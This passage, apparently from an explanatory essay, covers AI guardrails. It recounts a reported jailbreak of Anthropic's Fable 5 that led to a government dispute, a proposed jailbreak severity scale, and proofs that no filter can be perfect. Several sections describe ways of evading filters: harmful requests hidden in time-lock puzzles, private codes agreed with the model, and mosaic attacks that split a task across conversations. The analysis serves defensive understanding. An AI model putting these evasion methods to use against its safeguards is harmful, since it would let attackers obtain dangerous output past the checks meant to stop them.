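The two sides disagree about most of what happened in between. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. The privacy association IAPP, citing Politico, reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government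 had phoned at 1 p.m., demanded the models' removal within 90 minutes and given no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). People close to the company deny that it refused to fix anything.

Officials also blamed Anthropic for releasing the model at all. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official said the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. The company had also written at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, so officials could have read about the risk that day. That doesn't settle how quickly Anthropic should have responded once Amazon found a bypass.

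The severity of the government's response is a poor measure of how dangerous the bypass was, because some of the reasons for it had little to do with Fable 5's guardrail. Albergotti reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

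### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also said that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement hadn't mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

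Administration officials gave a far more alarming account. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. If so, the bypass exposed the abilities the safeguards were meant to block. But the officials didn't publish any evidence.

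Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the contents of the Amazon report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about whether the technique could also get more harmful output. The obvious test would be to try the same prompt on software with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but it doesn't describe a test like this.

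The exploit code also casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that the technique reached only routine defensive work. In its later list of what Fable 5 should block, Anthropic classes exploit development as a high-risk use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The demonstration may have been harmless because weaker models could also write the exploit code, but the guardrail should probably have stopped it under Anthropic's rules.

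The guardrail failed, but the published evidence doesn't show that the failure gave anyone a dangerous new ability. Withdrawing the model from everyone looks excessive on that evidence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was also on "very shaky legal ground", because its legal basis wasn't designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

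### The new classifier

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

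The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against other attacks.

The new classifier is an improvement, but it also wrongly flags more ordinary coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid because an attacker using the technique asks the model to find and fix flaws in code, as programmers often do. Anthropic didn't publish the number of extra false positives, so outsiders can't judge whether blocking the technique was worth the added disruption to programmers.

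### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

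- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools she already has.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill she needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily she could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores.

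The table gives estimated scores for the Amazon report under the criteria, first using Anthropic's account of the bypass and then the officials'.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | The officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models can do the same | At or near the top score of 4 |
| Breadth | Low, with a few simple flaws and one demonstration | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, because the request is simple | High |
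| Discoverability | Low while Amazon kept the technique private, and higher after Anthropic described it in public | The same |
| Level | CJS-0 | Near the top of the scale |

In June, the scale would have shown the two sides what to test. They disagreed about the capability gain, which alone can reduce the result to zero, so the scale would not have ended the argument. But a day of trying the technique on difficult software would have been more useful than hours of phone calls about whether the jailbreak was serious.

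Capability gain depends on when it is measured. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have been extremely valuable to attackers, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two other examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a database attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

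This makes sense for judging a single discovery, but it means that jailbreaks of the strongest models score lower as weaker models improve, even though attackers are better off than before. If every developer argues that its rivals' models can already do the same thing, none has a reason to tighten its safeguards.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. CVSS gave companies a common language, but many used the scores to decide what to repair first without checking whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system mattered. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, and none of the draft's four criteria measures that difference. The article also argues that an independent body should own the scale, since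 AI companies would otherwise be grading failures of their own products. In the Amazon case, for example, Anthropic itself ran the published comparison that would give the bypass a score of zero.

### Narrowing the biology and cybersecurity blocks

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology block. It had rewritten the classifier's plain-language rules, called its constitution, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It retrained the classifier after asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

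Users should now be able to ask about symptoms, lab results and coursework without a fallback, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it's hard to separate good uses from bad ones in these fields. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

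The classifier now fires 85% less often, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm it misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use material, but it didn't publish a rate. The improvement took about two months and seems to have come mostly from a better description of what to allow, much as detailed instructions helped Gemini 2.0 Flash.

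The next model, Fable 5.1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. The company also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. A bypass that let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities was part of the reason it was taken offline in June. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and for writing exploits still go to a weaker model.

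Anthropic explains in the Fable 5.1 system card that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. The model's classifiers still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than Opus 5's.

Professional biologists gained much less. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, ran Fable 5.1 more than 10,000 times on its own benchmarks. On one of them the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks and refused every long task. It never refused tasks about zebrafish, mice and other model organisms, but it often refused to interpret human genetic data, where the danger is less obvious. These results are consistent with the 85% figure, because Anthropic had loosened the rules for everyday questions and kept the block on research.

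LatchBio also found that many refusals came after the model had started work, typically once it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. The refusal rate also varied with the software used to run the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a tool called Pi, but 16.8% in Claude Code. A deployer should therefore measure false positives in its own product, even if the developer has published a rate for the same model.

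### Access for vetted users

A company can also relax a broad block by lifting it only for people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic notes that many high-risk tasks, such as breaking into a network, are the daily work of security professionals, and a classifier can't determine from the text who has permission.

Anthropic runs two such programmes. Security teams that join the Cyber Verification Program get reduced safeguards for work on systems they are authorised to protect. The programme first covered the Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced its extension to Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program loosens only the biology safeguards for biologists and leaves the others, such as those against hacking, in place.

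Vetting also requires predictions, but about people instead of text. A member may lie about her plans, or a thief may steal her password. Governments can also disagree with the company's choices. Before the export controls, Anthropic gave US officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and they approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic shortly before the dispute over Fable 5.

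The current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model with two levels of safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. For most work the difference is now small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. That average means little to a drug developer or a penetration tester if the classifiers redirect most of her work. She needs a place in one of the programmes to get the full model.

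## What can and cannot be guaranteed

Better engineering has reduced both false positives and false negatives, and for some policies enough of it can eliminate them. For other policies, there are proofs that no guardrail can be perfect, however much its designer knows about the model.

### A perfect guardrail, defined

In November 2026 Amer and colleagues set out when a perfect guardrail can exist. They use simplified versions of the parts of a real system:

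- A generator is a program that takes a prompt u and a seed r, which fixes its random choices, and returns an output G(u, r). It represents the language model.
- A policy is the set of all forbidden outputs. Every other output is permitted.
- A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict, either to block or to pass.
- A policy is decidable if some program can take any text, always finish, and correctly report whether the policy forbids it.

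An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The central theorem is that, if every finite text is a possible output for some prompt, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is short. If a program can decide the policy, the designer can use that program as her guard.

For the other half, suppose a designer has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a text w. The guard also takes as input a prompt that could have produced w, so she runs the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it produces w. The search may be impractically long, but it must end because every text is a possible output. She then gives the guard w and the prompt that produced it. Because the guard is never wrong, the search and the guard together form a program that decides whether the policy forbids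 any given text. If no such program can exist, an exact guard can't exist either.

Every guard for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many outputs. If it misclassified only 1,000, a programmer could store those outputs with the correct verdicts and have the guard check the list first. The repaired guard would make no mistakes, which is impossible because the policy is undecidable. The same argument works for any finite number of mistakes. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

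Using a language model as the guard doesn't help, because a language model is also a program. Amer and colleagues prove that a guard that makes random choices will still be wrong about some output at least half the time. They also prove that, if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no program can examine the code of every possible guard and determine whether that guard blocks all the forbidden texts. A regulator could verify a particular guard, but it can't have a tool that works for every guard a company might submit.

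### Banned phrases and harmful programs

Whether an answer contains a banned phrase is decidable. If the bank forbids the words "guaranteed return", a simple program can read each answer once and find every occurrence, with no false matches and very little compute. But this guard enforces only the wording, and ChatGPT's list of blocked names was not a good policy even though it was enforced exactly.

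A ban on programs that do harm is different because of a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish on a given input. Turing showed that no program can solve this problem for every program and input.

No program can always predict correctly whether another program will finish. Suppose one could, and call it H. A programmer could then write a program called D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program will finish, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

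No guard can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, because it would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Take any program M and put it inside a larger one that first runs M, without letting it affect anything outside, and then deletes the user's files. The larger program does harm only if M finishes, so classifying it correctly would also determine whether M finishes.

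Even a short program can be very hard to classify. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and delete the user's files if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To determine whether this program is harmful, a guard would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

Running a program can prove that it is harmful, because a harmful program eventually does harm. But a program that has run for a year without doing harm might still do some tomorrow.

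Amer and colleagues show that no guard can block every false statement of ordinary arithmetic and pass every true one. This result follows from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The policy becomes decidable if the statements involve only addition. Restrictions can also make a ban on harmful programs decidable. For instance, a guard can enforce a rule against programs that delete files within their first million steps by running each program for a million steps in isolation.

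### What the theorem leaves open

Real models don't meet the theorem's main assumption, because they stop at a maximum length. The number of possible outputs is then finite, so an exact guard exists. In principle, it could store the correct verdict for every output.

But a stored list would be absurdly large. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 has

100,000^400 = 10^2,000

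possible answers of 400 tokens, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A particular policy might have a much cheaper exact guard. But for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the exact guard for every maximum length, so shortening the answers doesn't tell a designer how to build one.

The theorem also has little bearing on the bank's rule against recommending funds. Decidability applies only to a precisely defined set of texts, and the compliance officer and the head of customer service haven't agreed on which texts belong in the set.

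Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still have a low average error if those texts almost never occur. Suppose a finite collection of answers accounts for 99.9% of everything a chatbot writes. A guard that passes only the permitted answers in this collection lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of answers. Such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones. But somebody would have to judge every answer in the collection correctly, and the collection would be enormous because chatbots seldom repeat themselves word for word.

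A low average error is also less reassuring when some users are attackers, who look for the rare texts that the guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss each time somebody uses the system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ.

Here α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. The bound assumes that losses are never negative, so gains from ordinary use can't cancel the damage.

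Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $5 million. These numbers are invented. The bound is then

0.00001 × 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $1 per use,

or $1 million for every million uses. Yet successful attacks make up only two in every ten million uses, so they would hardly affect the guard's average error.

Reducing any one of the three numbers tenfold reduces the bound tenfold. A company that can't improve its classifier can still cut the expected loss by vetting its users or limiting what the system can do. The success probability, σ, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the attacker. If a team of testers never gets through, σ may be zero for that team but much higher for a better one.

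### Filters that have less time than the model

Amer and colleagues ask whether an exact guard can exist, with no limit on its running time. A real filter has to finish within seconds. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what a filter can do with much less computing time than the model it protects.

Ball and colleagues first consider input filters, which must accept ordinary prompts and reject those that lead to harmful answers. They assume that a filter's designers don't trust the model but can send it prompts and study its answers while building the filter. They prove that for some models no such filter exists, if a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle is secure.

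A time-lock puzzle is a message that takes little time to lock but a long calculation to open. Each step of the calculation needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. Suppose opening a puzzle takes ten seconds and the filter has half a second to check a prompt. An attacker can hide a harmful request in the puzzle and place it inside a prompt that the filter can't tell from an ordinary one. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and then follows the hidden request.

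The assumption about computing time is realistic. Deployers want filters that use a small fraction of the model's computing time, and Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of who makes sure the filter is safe. The assumption about the model is much less realistic, because the proof uses a model specially built to look for these puzzles, open them and obey the contents. Ordinary chatbots aren't built that way, and the researchers admit that their model may be contrived. But it behaves exactly like a normal model on almost all ordinary prompts, so a tester who used only such prompts would be unlikely to notice the difference.

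Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running financial programs on a shared ledger. Thieves stole more than $60 million by using a flaw that some people had considered a theoretical curiosity. The attack is a good reason to take the proof seriously, but it doesn't show that current models have the weakness.

The researchers' theorem supports the claim that no method of building fast external prompt filters will work for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model. If the model solves a puzzle that hides a harmful request and replies with plain instructions for a weapon, an output guardrail can still recognise them. A linear probe may also help because it reads the model's activations after the model has solved the puzzle, but nobody has proved that a probe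 would recognise the hidden request.

The proof also assumes that the time-lock puzzles are secure, which nobody has proved. The main version uses the same kind of large number as RSA, a common encryption method, and a large enough quantum computer could break it. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles that may resist quantum computers, using lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions.

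AI companies have recently found weaknesses in some cryptography, but this assumption has held so far. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The attack is far from practical, and Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that experts also noted that RSA was unaffected.

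### Harm that the answer doesn't reveal

Ball and colleagues have a separate result about output filters, for a different setting. The filter receives both the prompt and the answer, and it may have more computing time than the model. Only the outside world determines how harmful an answer is, and the researchers represent it by an oracle, an imaginary device that measures the harm of any answer. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle while the system is in use, although both may have learned from earlier examples of harmful and harmless answers.

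Under the same kind of cryptographic assumption, for every model there is a second model, about as fast, and a definition of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. The second model can hide harmful content in its answers. The oracle that defines harm can recover this content, but recovering it takes longer than any efficient filter can run.

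This is a strange way for an answer to be harmful, and the theorem doesn't show that real harms work like this. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when it's easy to tell from an answer whether it is harmful. The bank can recognise a fund recommendation from the words, so the theorem doesn't rule out its guardrail.

The result is a better warning about answers whose consequences are hard to foresee. The researchers give the example of a complicated business plan that would reduce costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. A design for a new protein could be similar if the only way to find out whether the protein is poisonous is to make and test it. A guardrail that inspects the design could then only estimate the risk.

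### Codes and combined answers

A short, simple answer can also be impossible to judge if it has a private meaning. Suppose a customer and the chatbot have agreed that "Our branch opens at nine" means "Buy the Hartwell fund". To her the sentence is a recommendation, but to everyone else it is about opening hours.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under three assumptions, the only consistent policies for an output guardrail are to forbid every output or none. The assumptions are that the model can apply any code the user describes, that the guardrail has no information about which codes the user can read, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded. If any text is forbidden, every other sentence could then be that text in code, so a guardrail that has to rule out this possibility must block everything.

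The theorem applies even when outputs have a maximum length. This doesn't contradict Amer and colleagues, because their policy is a fixed set of texts, while in Glukhov and colleagues' version, whether a text is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode.

Real models apply codes imperfectly, as the tests on Claude Opus 4 showed, although tools for running programs can help them. The user also has to explain the code to the model, usually in her request, where an exchange classifier can inspect it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover guardrails that judge requests and answers together.

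Glukhov and colleagues' other argument does apply to such guardrails. An attacker can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine the answers. They call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Its parts can be ordinary pieces of code that honest programmers also need, so a guardrail that checks each conversation separately finds nothing to block.

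Even a guardrail that permits only two answers can let other information through. Suppose the bank's chatbot may say only "good morning" or "good afternoon", and the bank sells eight funds. If the two greetings represent 1 and 0, three of them can identify one fund, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A customer could collect each greeting in a separate conversation and work out which fund the model would recommend. Enough greetings could spell out any text. This works only if the model follows her code and no input filter stops the requests.

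The bank could have the chatbot choose from 500 answers that its staff had approved. Staff could easily check each answer on its own, but 500 answers form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. Glukhov and colleagues note that checking every combination could take an unreasonable amount of work, and a chatbot with a fixed list of answers would also be much less useful.

Mosaic attacks are limited in practice because the attacker has to know which parts she needs and how they fit together. For example, a model that writes every letter of the alphabet has not revealed the recipe for a poison. The danger is greatest when an attacker knows the general plan but can't produce some of the parts, or when the model will also explain the plan. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling who may use the system and monitoring what users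 do.

### What published training data would change

These limits have different causes, so the table shows what each guardrail lacks and what could help. The training data supplies none of it.

| Limit | What the guardrail lacks | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that may do harm | A method that always reaches the right verdict | Limits on what the programs can do, or a way to stop them while they run |
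| Requests hidden in time-lock puzzles | Computing time | A filter with as much time as the model, or access to the model's activations |
| Harm that only the outside world reveals | Knowledge of the consequences | Experiments, or observation of what happens afterwards |
| Private codes | The meaning of the code | The request in which the user explained it |
| Harmless answers that are harmful together | The other answers and the user's plan | Records that connect her conversations |

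Even if every developer published its training data, the halting problem would remain unsolvable and the filter would still have only half a second. An attacker may also use a newly invented code that the data does not contain. In the City 50337 experiment, by contrast, the training data contained all the clues to the hidden fact.

Ball and colleagues have two further versions of their theorem in which the model holds a secret key for decoding harmful requests, so even a filter with far more time than the model fails. If somebody had planted that key through the training data as a deliberate back door, publishing the data might expose it. Publishing the data would not help against the time-lock version, in which the filter's designers could know everything about the model and still lack the time to open the puzzle.

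By contrast, a rule against copying ten consecutive words from a fixed set of books is decidable, but only someone who has the books can enforce it exactly.

### Blocking an action instead of a meaning

Guarantees about what a system does can be much stronger than guarantees about what its text means. Suppose the bank replaces its chatbot with an agent, a model that can also use the bank's software. The bank can't build a perfect detector of investment advice, but it can have the order system reject every purchase the agent attempts, so that the agent never buys a fund.

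Amer and colleagues define a monitor as a program that checks each action just before it happens and can stop it. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. This is easy for a list of forbidden actions, because the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list.

A monitor can stop a program from deleting a user's files without predicting whether it will try. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and delete the files if it finds one. A guard would have to settle the conjecture to predict whether the program will ever delete the files, but a monitor can let the program run and stop it if it tries to.

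A monitor can also add up actions over time. Suppose the agent may send a new recipient no more than $1,000 a day. If it tries to send $600 twice in one day, the monitor stops the second payment because the total would be $1,200. Splitting the payment therefore doesn't get around the limit, whereas splitting the task does help in a mosaic attack because the monitor can't add up harmless answers the way it adds up payments.

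This guarantee holds only if the bank describes the forbidden action in terms the monitor can check, such as an amount and an account number. The monitor must observe every such action, so the agent must have no unmonitored way to pay, such as asking a second agent to do it. The monitor must also be able to stop the payment before the money leaves. Because it can only stop actions, it can't enforce a duty, such as sending every customer a receipt.

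Delivering text is also an action, but treating it as one doesn't make the text's meaning easier to judge. A monitor can exactly enforce a rule against the agent emailing addresses outside the bank. But to enforce a rule against emailing investment advice, somebody must first classify each email, which is the original problem of judging what text means.

Sometimes the bank can check a later action instead of the agent's output. If the agent persuades a customer to buy the Hartwell fund in a way that no classifier recognises, and she buys through the bank, its order system can hold the purchase until a human adviser has spoken to her. The bank can't stop a purchase she makes elsewhere.

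### How to word a guarantee

A promise that a chatbot will never give investment advice depends on meaning, so the bank can't keep it exactly by inspecting answers, unless it blocks nearly everything. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead, together with the kind of use and the kind of attacker it applies to. A company should also separate what it has proved from what it has only measured. The bank might publish this:

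- **Ordinary use:** Between January and March, reviewers checked 30,000 randomly chosen answers and found no fund recommendations. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers contained one.
- **Attack:** Twenty paid testers who had read the policy spent 200 hours trying to obtain a recommendation. They succeeded in 3 of 4,000 conversations.
- **Actions:** The chatbot cannot buy or sell investments, because the order system rejects every instruction it sends.
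- **Wrong blocks:** In the same three months, the guardrail blocked about 1 in 500 allowed answers.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 for ordinary use comes from the earlier approximation 3 / n, with n = 30,000. At 20 seconds an answer, the reviewers would need about 167 hours to read that many, which is feasible for a bank. To promise 1 in 10 million, they would have to read 30 million answers, which would take about 19 years of continuous reading.

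The measured figures can go out of date. A stock-market crash would change what customers ask, and next year's attackers may be better than this year's testers, so the bank should say when it will repeat the measurements. The statement about purchases remains true whatever customers ask, as long as every order passes through the system that rejects them, and an engineer can check that without knowing anything about the model.

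The statement should include the rate of wrong blocks because blocking can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues argue that a guardrail may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. A bank that blocked every mention of funds could easily promise that its chatbot would give no investment advice, but the chatbot might then fail to warn a customer that a fund she was just offered by phone was a fraud.
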